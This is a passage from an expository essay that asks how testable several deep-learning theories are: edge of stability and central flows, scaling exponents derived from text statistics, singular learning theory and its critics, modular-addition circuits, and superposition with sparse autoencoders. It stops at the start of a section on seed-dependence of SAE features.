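In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues showed that this assumption is usually false for neural networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which an image network was trained with a learning rate of 0.01, making the threshold 200. The sharpness climbed to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, with the sharpness hovering around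 200 while the loss fell over the long run. The 2021 team called this regime the edge of stability.

The threshold follows from a line of algebra and was known long before anyone observed networks training at it. The claim that networks climb to the threshold and stay there came from experiments, and the explanations for it are postdictions. Simon and colleagues therefore class the edge of stability, like scaling laws, as a simple empirical law.

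Even so, the theory now allows risky predictions about new networks. A forecaster can register that sharpness will plateau at 100 with a learning rate of 0.02, or at 200 with a learning rate of 0.01. Without the theory, there would be no reason to expect either value. No one can yet derive why the sharpness rises, so a forecaster can predict where the plateau will be but not whether or when the network will reach it.

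### Central flows

In 2023 Alex Damian and two colleagues explained why training survives at the edge. Let w̄ be the point around which the weights are swinging, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The term xSu drives the swings, but it changes sign with x and so averages out over time. The term ½x²∇S keeps the same sign because x² is always positive. It points towards higher sharpness, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every swing also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger swings push harder, so the network stabilises itself. Older analyses missed this effect because they left out the ½x²∇S term.

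Following each swing is hard, especially when several directions are unstable at once and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen and colleagues averaged over the swings instead. They call the resulting smooth path a central flow:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². When one direction is unstable, they find it by requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, which gives

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

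Suppose η is 0.02, ordinary downhill movement would raise the sharpness by 0.5 per step, and |∇S|² is 10,000. Then σ² must be 0.005 to hold the sharpness steady, which means swings of about 0.07. Smaller swings would let the sharpness rise, and larger ones would lower it.

So the central flow takes the plateau as an input, but it predicts the size of the swings, the path of the weights, the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs, with no constants to fit. The team tested these predictions on six architectures, including a transformer and a convolutional network, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. They ran the real training method and the central flow from the same starting weights. The two generally stayed close, while the standard approximation, which leaves out σ², drifted far away once training reached the edge. The same approach worked for RMSProp, a method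 that adapts its step sizes during training.

The team compared the flow with that weaker approximation instead of setting a tolerance, and describes the match as good "to a first approximation". The match gets worse as the learning rate increases. At very high learning rates, a real run sometimes diverges halfway through. The central flow never does, so it cannot predict this failure. It is also less accurate for networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, a very common activation function, and for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

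A bigger restriction is that the theory assumes every step uses the whole training set and the optimizer has no momentum (a running average of past gradients). Language model developers train on small random batches with Adam, which has momentum. Theorists have begun to study these cases, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites work on each. But even a perfect central flow would treat the loss as a black box, so it could support a claim that a training run will be stable, but not one about what the network will learn.

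### An exponent derived from text

Fitted scaling laws include an exponent for how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives this exponent from two properties of the text. The derivation covers models that are large enough and trained well enough that only the amount of text limits their performance.

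One property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the previous n tokens falls towards a floor roughly as n^(−γ). The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For tokens n apart, it falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.

The derivation compares signal with noise. In a text of P tokens, random variation in how often pairs of tokens occur is about 1/√P. A model can detect a link across n tokens only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that range, its loss above the floor equals the uncertainty that remains with a context of that length. It therefore falls as P^(−α), with

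α = γ / (2β)

Using the values measured for TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, 100 times as much text makes the noise ten times smaller and the useful context about 14 times longer. This divides the loss above the floor by 2.3.

The team trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on TinyStories and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and compared their loss curves with this formula.

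| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Derived α | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured α, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured α, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

This is a good result for a formula with no adjustable parameters. The two published fits of the Chinchilla formula put its exponent for text at 0.285 and 0.366, so someone without the theory could reasonably have expected anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Over that range, the TinyStories prediction scores 0.91 on Meehl's index and the WikiText prediction scores 0.83.

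But the agreement on TinyStories weakens as the fit includes more text. With 12 points, the middle of the measured interval is 0.162 instead of the predicted 0.185. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much text at 0.185 and about 72 times as much at 0.162. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the useful context approaches the longest context the model can handle, which may explain the drift. But they also seem to have fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, and an unsubtracted floor would also flatten the curve. It would have helped to fix beforehand which points count (a validity gate), for example only those where the useful context is under a tenth of the model's limit.

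The theory also predicts that loss curves measured separately for each context length should fall on top of one another when their axes are rescaled using γ and β. The team tested this and found that they mostly do. The exception is a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the model's loss curve still fits the original 0.185. The team does not explain this discrepancy.

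To obtain γ, the team used the losses of trained models as estimates of the remaining uncertainty, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. This does not quite match the abstract's claim that the prediction comes from the statistics of language alone. The prediction isn't circular, since γ describes how the loss changes with context length and α how it changes with the amount of text. Models of several types also gave similar values of γ. But the team had to train some models before it could make the forecast. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ is based on only three points.

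The most doubtful assumption is that models quickly learn to use whatever context the data make available. The team checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and it held. They expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. In an artificial language, convolutional networks did better than the formula allows, and a new architecture might do the same with real text. A safety argument based on the exponent would then be too optimistic, like one based on the kernel theory.

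All the tests were small-scale. The useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while developers now train models on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. As with the kernel theory, the predictions and measurements appeared together, with no record of which came first. A better test would be easy to arrange, because the formula is now public and the longest GPT-2-style runs took about two days on one processor. Someone could estimate γ and β for a third collection of text from a modest model, then register the exponent and the points to be fitted before training larger models.

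### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory has closer ties to safety research. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI to early steam engines, which engineers built before they had the science to prevent disasters. He hopes the theory will connect a model's training data to the structures that form inside it.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learners. Such a learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads its confidence over all possible weights and shifts it as data arrive. For any region of weight space, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy:

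F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the lowest loss in the region. The learner's confidence in a region is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner favours regions with low free energy F. The learning coefficient λ penalises complexity. It measures how quickly the volume of weights with a loss within ε of L shrinks as ε decreases. If that volume shrinks as ε^λ, a small λ means that many different weights do almost equally well.

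If a model has two weights, a and w, and its loss is a² + w², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead a²w², either weight can be large when the other is close to zero, so the low-loss weights form a cross along the two axes. The area of the cross shrinks only about as fast as √ε, so λ is ½. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. Models whose low-loss weights form crosses or similar shapes are called singular, and their λ can be much lower.

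The formula could be used to predict when a network will switch from one solution to another, which is why the theory appeals to people who want to know when a model will acquire some new internal structure. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy because its lower λ outweighs its higher loss. Above about 54,500 examples, the complicated one has the lower free energy. Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent, argues that with enough data such a switch mainly requires the later solution to have the higher λ. He points to a test of this by Chen and colleagues in a toy network.

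### Where the exact value is available

Calculating λ is very difficult, but mathematicians have done it for some simple models. The most useful case is linear networks, whose neurons only multiply and add. One example has a single input, a single output and h hidden neurons, and its correct answer is always zero. Its loss is (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_h w_h)². Only the sum in parentheses has to be close to zero for the loss to be small, so λ is ½ at any width. With 128 hidden neurons, the network has 256 weights, and the rule for ordinary models would give λ = 128.

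For more realistic networks, researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly around a trained solution, with a pull towards low loss, and recording how far the loss rises on average. *The Local Learning Coefficient* presents a version of this method that works at large scale, and applies it to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters as well as to image and language models. For the linear networks, theory gives the value of λ and the experimenter cannot adjust it, so a wrong estimate would be obvious. This tests the estimator, but it doesn't show that the free-energy formula describes the networks people use, for which theory gives no value of λ to compare with the estimate.

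### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't apply to realistic networks. Watanabe's formula holds when the number of parameters is fixed and the data grow without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula might need an exponentially large amount of data to become accurate.

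He also points out that singularities are fragile. Adding a tiny multiple of a² + w² to the loss a²w² in the earlier example makes the cross disappear at fine scales and raises λ from ½ to 1. Real data and architectures are full of small imperfections like this, so a theorist who finds a neat singular model of a network can't assume that the network's true λ is close to the model's.

Vaintrob acknowledges that these objections show only that the theory could fail, so he gives two cases where he thinks it does. One is modular addition, a task in which small networks learn to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Physicists have analysed Bayesian learning of this task with a different method, mean-field theory, and found that each neuron's weights behave approximately like a random draw from a fixed distribution. Experiments confirmed their results. The main part of the free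 energy is then proportional to the number of neurons, with a constant that depends on this distribution. In singular learning theory, λ must be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), but this constant isn't rational, and no single singularity is responsible for it.

His other case is low-rank factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. The exact Bayesian answer depends only on the table's singular values, which measure its strength along different directions. The singular theory gives a useful answer if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that in trained networks they shrink gradually, with the i-th value proportional to about i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). At an exponent of 0.4, the 10th value is 40 per cent of the first, the 100th is 16 per cent and the 1,000th is 6 per cent, so no clear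 cutoff separates small values from large ones. He reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. This is what he means by a failure to first order, an error in the main term that a small correction could not repair.

Modular addition is the stronger case because experiments support the rival calculation. For low-rank factorisation, Vaintrob leaves out most of the mathematics, and he calls the step from a real network to a single table of weights "sketchy".

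### The replies

Vaintrob's later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, drew more of a response. It concerns a network with 128 hidden neurons and 256 weights that has to output zero for every input. Unlike those in the linear example, its neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The network is exactly singular, so the fragility objection doesn't apply and this is the most favorable case for the theory.

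Vaintrob splits the network's output into a series of increasingly wiggly curves. The wigglier ones are so faint that a learner needs enormous amounts of data to detect them, and they add nothing to the estimated λ until it does. He predicted that the estimate should grow as the square of log n, so going from 1,000 to a million examples would roughly quadruple it. A sampling experiment matched his prediction, though he warns that such sampling is unreliable. He put the final value of λ at 64 and concluded that no realistic amount of data would be enough for the estimate to reach that value.

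The value of 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in Melbourne who works on the theory, pointed out that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob with the same correction. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob conceded the error but maintained that reaching the limit still takes far too much data. His original figure for the data needed must have been too high, since a rising estimate reaches a lower limit sooner. Gerraty seemed willing to accept the weaker claim for this network, but he objected to Vaintrob's statement that the choice of activation function hardly matters, because in a two-layer linear network λ doesn't depend on width at all. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and some unusual activation functions.

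Proponents had already acknowledged part of the problem. Murfet, replying to an earlier critic in the discussion of *My criticism of singular learning theory*, listed among the open questions whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice and how a Bayesian learner relates to a network trained by gradient descent. He thought the theory was close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise well, but not why neural networks in particular do. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue in *Almost Bayesian* that late in training, under reasonable settings, the weights are distributed much as a modified Bayesian learner's would be. That would partly answer the question about gradient descent, but it doesn't address the amount of data the formula needs.

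### The measurement without the theory

Vaintrob's criticism does not apply to the estimates of λ, which measure how quickly the loss rises around a trained network and are informative whether or not a singularity is the cause. He and Nina Panickssery found that in modular addition the estimate tracks the length of the description of what the network has learned, which distinguishes networks that learned the general rule from ones that memorised the answers. Timaeus, a research organisation that works on the theory, has used related measurements to study attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) and the effects of changing the training data. Vaintrob admires this work but thinks it relies on general links between physics and Bayesian learning, and would still hold if the singular theory did not apply.

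A safety researcher who sees the estimated λ jump during training, and then finds that a new structure formed at the same time, has a useful detector, but her result is a postdiction. To test the detector, she could register what size of jump counts and which structure she expects to find, then apply both to a new training run. To test the theory itself, she would have to use the losses and λ values of two known solutions to calculate how much data makes a Bayesian learner switch between them, and register that number before sampling at different amounts of data.

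## How small networks do modular addition

Researchers need a precise account of the structures networks learn before they can preregister which one they expect to find. Interpretability researchers have come closest to such an account for modular addition, the clock arithmetic that Vaintrob used against singular learning theory. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. The task is small enough to check every input, so researchers can identify specific errors in a claim about the circuit, the part of the network that does the calculation.

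### The algorithm with p = 7

If p is 7, the correct answer to 3 + 5 is 1. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of 1.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

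For 3 and 5 this gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. This cosine is largest when c is correct.

It can do the same with the numbers spaced k times as far apart, where k is called the frequency. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
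|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer with one frequency, and 1.60 higher with two. Extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. If p is 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

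### Taking one network apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a small transformer trained with p = 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on the others until roughly the 10,000th pass, when it quickly became almost perfect. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

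The network's embedding consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Cosines of the form in the table accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

Such patterns could be by-products, so the team also ran ablations, deleting parts of the computation and measuring the effect on the loss. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only 40 of the 12,769 components, all at those frequencies, lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

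The team found the five frequencies by inspecting the trained network, so they were not a prediction. Predicting them before training would have been remarkable, because there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from the 56 available. But the frequencies change with the random seed, as seen in four more networks.

| Network | Frequencies used | Loss | Loss without those frequencies | Loss with only those frequencies |
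|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Random guessing gives a loss of 4.7. The team presumably already knew the algorithm before analysing these networks, so its form was a prediction here that could have failed. They did not predict the number of frequencies.

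Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when grokking will happen. They found that the loss calculated from the key frequencies alone starts to fall before the ordinary test loss does, which is an early sign of grokking. But the key frequencies are known only once training ends. They suggest a variant that checks all 56 frequencies, which could be used during training.

### Shuffling five cards

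Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the algorithm is a special case of a rule for any group, meaning any set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. A matrix (a square table of numbers) can represent each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency has its own set of them, called a representation. Under the proposed rule, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

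In a network trained to combine two shuffles of five cards, two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. Using only those two lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the matrix product for the more important representation raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. The team found similar evidence for seven groups and two architectures.

Chughtai and colleagues wanted to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar circuits. If it holds, researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones. For five cards, they expected networks to learn one or both of the two four-dimensional representations, the smallest that tell all 120 shuffles apart, and they expected the choice between the two to be arbitrary. Both expectations were wrong. Across 50 training runs, networks often learned five-dimensional representations,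 and they learned one of the four-dimensional ones more often than the other. The team therefore gave up the strong claim that networks learn the same features every time. They kept the weaker claim that every network follows the general rule, but that which representations it learns is somewhat arbitrary.

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this weaker claim too. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they recreated the set-up for five and six cards and found a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron helps to check where one card ends up. Suppose a neuron helps to check whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card to some place, and the second must then move it from there to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each shuffle.

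| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first shuffle moves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second shuffle fills place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel only when the two places match. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second fills place 1 from place 4, the sum is −4, and the combined shuffle does not bring the card to place 1. Neurons of this type output only positive sums, so the network needs others with the signs reversed. Together, the checks for all 25 pairs of places identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that pass a given check form a coset, which gives the account its name.

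### Why the same ablation supports both accounts

A matrix in the four-dimensional representation has 16 entries. Apart from a constant, any signal that depends only on where one card goes is a weighted sum of these entries. Deleting them therefore destroys both the coset circuit and matrix multiplication, while deleting everything else leaves both intact. So the ablation identifies the information the network uses but doesn't show which of the two methods it applies.

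The coset account also explains, after the fact, a result that had surprised Chughtai's team and that the size of the representations did not explain. Some neurons followed the six cosets of a set of 20 shuffles, and signals of that kind fall within a five-dimensional representation.

Lee and colleagues call this difficulty underdetermination and illustrate it with an example from translation. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether a neuron responds to "doctor" or to "male". A researcher can resolve this by testing the model on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. No such input exists for card shuffles, because the team can already test all 14,400 pairs and both accounts give the right answer on each. Researchers can tell the accounts apart only by examining an intermediate step where the two differ. Stander and colleagues ran causal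 experiments on the properties of their proposed circuit, but concluded that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers soon disagreed about modular addition too. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that the algorithm depends on the architecture. Transformers with ordinary, trainable attention tended to add the angles, as Nanda's did (the "clock" algorithm). Those with fixed, uniform attention instead averaged the two points on the circle (the "pizza" algorithm). Some networks contained both.

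For 3 and 5 with p = 7, the midpoint lies at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling this gives 411.4° again, so the midpoint's angle is enough to find the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle depends on how far apart the two numbers are on it. The distance is 0.62 for 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which lie almost opposite each other. Deleting a frequency would damage both a pizza and a clock, but only the pizza should give a weaker signal for such pairs at any one frequency.

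McCracken and colleagues tried to reunite the two. They had expected networks to use the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. If p is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are 6 apart, so it can supply the remainder after division by 6. But networks often learned only one frequency that divided p, alongside others that did not.

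The team therefore relaxed the claim. With p = 67, the same neuron responds almost identically to numbers 6 apart, and the similarity weakens with each further step of 6. They call a set of numbers spaced this way an approximate coset, and propose that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all narrow down the answer by combining several of these sets. They see Stander's cosets as the exact version of the same idea.

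This restated claim is harder to refute. As the team notes, any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies the team's theorem about approximate cosets, so finding cosets adds no further test once the sine waves are established. The team tested the part that could fail, that neurons follow sine waves, by replacing neurons with fitted waves in ten networks at each of a wide range of training settings. Accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent in all ten, though the later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

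Their theory also gives the number of frequencies m that a network needs, from a partly heuristic calculation:

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here δ is the minimum lead that the right answer must have, as a share of the top score, and ρ is the probability that randomly chosen frequencies achieve it. If δ is 0.156 and ρ is 0.5, the condition reduces to m > ln p, which is 4.7 for p = 113 and 8.5 for p = 4,999. If δ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, m must exceed 15 for p = 113. The team acknowledges that it is unclear which values describe real networks, so the theory predicts how the required m grows with p but not its actual value.

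They tested this on networks with p from 3 to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts very well. Earlier theory, for networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, gave about p/2 frequencies, or 2,499 for the largest p, so the result could easily have been different. However, the team changed the training settings as p grew. In the networks without attention, the penalty on large weights was 10,000 times smaller at p = 4,999 than at p = 3, which might have affected the counts. They also don't know why adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces the number of frequencies from about p/2 to a handful.

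### Later tests

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on modular multiplication follows the familiar algorithm, but adds exponents. For example, every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysed in terms of exponents, the network used few frequencies. Multiplication had looked like a counterexample because networks trained on it seemed to use nearly every frequency. The paper attributes this to analysing them with the frequencies of addition, which was a wrong auxiliary assumption. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network normally used to generate images.

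Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, went further and calculated, before training a network, where it should end up. For five cards, they start from the symmetry of the task and require a representation that distinguishes all the shuffles. The smallest candidates are the two four-dimensional representations that Chughtai's team had expected, each filling 16 of the 120 input dimensions. The theory does not determine which one a network will use.

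At the start of training, about 13 per cent of the embedding lies in such a subspace by chance. By the end of ordinary runs, the median share was 90.5 per cent. When the team confined networks to the subspace from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. These were risky predictions, and anyone can recompute the subspace from the task. But a median doesn't show whether a minority of networks learned something else, as many of Chughtai's did.

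Jeong and colleagues also calculated an accuracy limit of 1/60 for a network that receives only the parity of each shuffle (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps). Parity rules out half of the 120 possible answers and leaves 60 equally likely ones. No network exceeded the limit, but because the limit is a theorem, this result can reveal errors in the code but isn't evidence about how networks learn.

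### Proofs and pass marks

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy. In the worked example with two frequencies, the ideal score for the right answer is 1.60 above the next highest. If someone proves that each of the network's actual scores is within 0.79 of the ideal one, the right answer must always win, so accuracy is 100 per cent. If the errors are larger, they can count only the inputs for which the lead is still big enough, and the guaranteed accuracy is lower. Running the network on every input would also give its accuracy, without any understanding of how it works, so the explanation has to make the proof shorter than that check.

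Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Small unexplained errors were a major obstacle because they add up as they pass through the network. A proof doesn't show that its explanation is the only correct one, though researchers could compare rival explanations by the length of the proofs they allow and the tightness of the resulting bounds.

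*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that researchers should fix numerical pass marks before analysing a circuit, so that they can't quietly weaken a claim that fails. McCann set four for a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. The explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs and its weights to within stated errors. It also had to predict the effects of altering connections and of deleting components, each with a correlation above 0.99.

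The explanation failed the test of output error, which was 1.74 times the allowed amount. It passed the other three tests, but McCann admits that it could not have failed them. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. McCann had also replaced the planned method of predicting the effects, which did badly, with one that is mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The tests became informative only when McCann applied the explanation to networks trained from other seeds. The correlations for those networks were between 0.52 and 0.69, and McCann now proposes that the networks do the same computation in rotated internal coordinates.

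A pass mark is therefore useful only if a wrong explanation would fail to meet it. For modular addition, a researcher could preregister how much weaker the signal at each frequency should be when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. The signal should drop sharply if the network uses the pizza algorithm and not at all if it uses the clock algorithm, so the measurement could count against either explanation.

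## Sparse autoencoders and the search for features

A network that does modular addition has to represent little more than two numbers and their sum. A language model may represent many thousands of things, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is a question, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers call these things features, and the best-known method for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A complete list would be valuable for safety because someone could check it for features involved in deceiving or manipulating people. The method is based on superposition, a theory of how networks store features.

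### More features than dimensions

For each token, every layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which give a position in a space with one dimension per number. According to the theory, each feature has its own direction in this space, so Arabic text moves the activations some distance along the Arabic direction. Features do not affect each other if their directions are at right angles, but a layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other.

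A network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, few of them interfere at once and the next layer can filter out the faint signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that the layer width needed to read features back with a single linear map grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires a layer almost four times as wide.

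Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do use superposition. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error of x′, with more weight on important features. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

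For the smallest cases, the team could calculate which arrangement is best. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, each is active with probability p, and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network stores one feature and always guesses the average for the other, its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and its expected loss is p²/3. Storing both is better when p is below 4/7. The team calculated a map of the best arrangement for many combinations of sparsity and importance. Both this map and the one from trained networks had sharp boundaries. The calculation has no constants to fit, so it could easily have failed, though the team published it together with the results.

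Larger toy networks produced a pattern that surprised the team. It had defined the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the share of a dimension that the feature gets, as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Two features in opposite directions get 1/2 each, and the five features of a pentagon get 2/5 each. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at these fractions and at a few others, including 3/4, 2/3 and 3/8. The team explained them afterwards by the geometry of spacing points on a sphere, so these numbers are postdictions. It also doubted that they would carry over to real networks.

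Elhage and colleagues called it a major prediction of their theory that sparser features lead to more superposition, but for real networks the theory did not predict how much more. They supported the prediction with something they already knew, that the later layers of an image network contain more neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They also had no firm definition of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but this is hard to check in the network being studied. A feature also does not have to be a single direction, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites interpretable features with a more complicated geometry.

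### What an SAE does

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations x of one layer:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, and fᵢ is how active feature i is. There are usually many times more features than the layer has dimensions. The first part of the loss measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. The second part is a sparsity penalty on the total activity of the features, and λ sets its strength. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly, such as TopK, which keeps only the k most active.

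Suppose the activations are often (0.6, 0.8). An SAE with one direction along each axis can reconstruct them exactly, using feature values of 0.6 and 0.8, and its penalty is 1.4λ. An SAE with a direction pointing at (0.6, 0.8) needs only one feature with a value of 1, and its penalty is λ. Training therefore favours directions that often occur on their own. The claim that the network itself uses these directions is an auxiliary assumption.

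*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of the SAEs had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated this feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly. The team expected a good set of features to let people monitor a model for a particular feature and change its behaviour predictably. Elhage and colleagues had been more ambitious, hoping for a list of features complete enough to help show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone.

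These hopes imply at least three predictions. SAEs that researchers train separately should find the same features. SAEs should do better on trained networks than on random ones. And a few SAE features should be enough to detect something like harmful intent, even in unfamiliar prompts. Researchers say they expected versions of all three, but they reported these expectations along with the results and gave no numbers. (One study of the geometry of SAE features did preregister its predictions, and a later section covers it.)

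### Different seeds, different features

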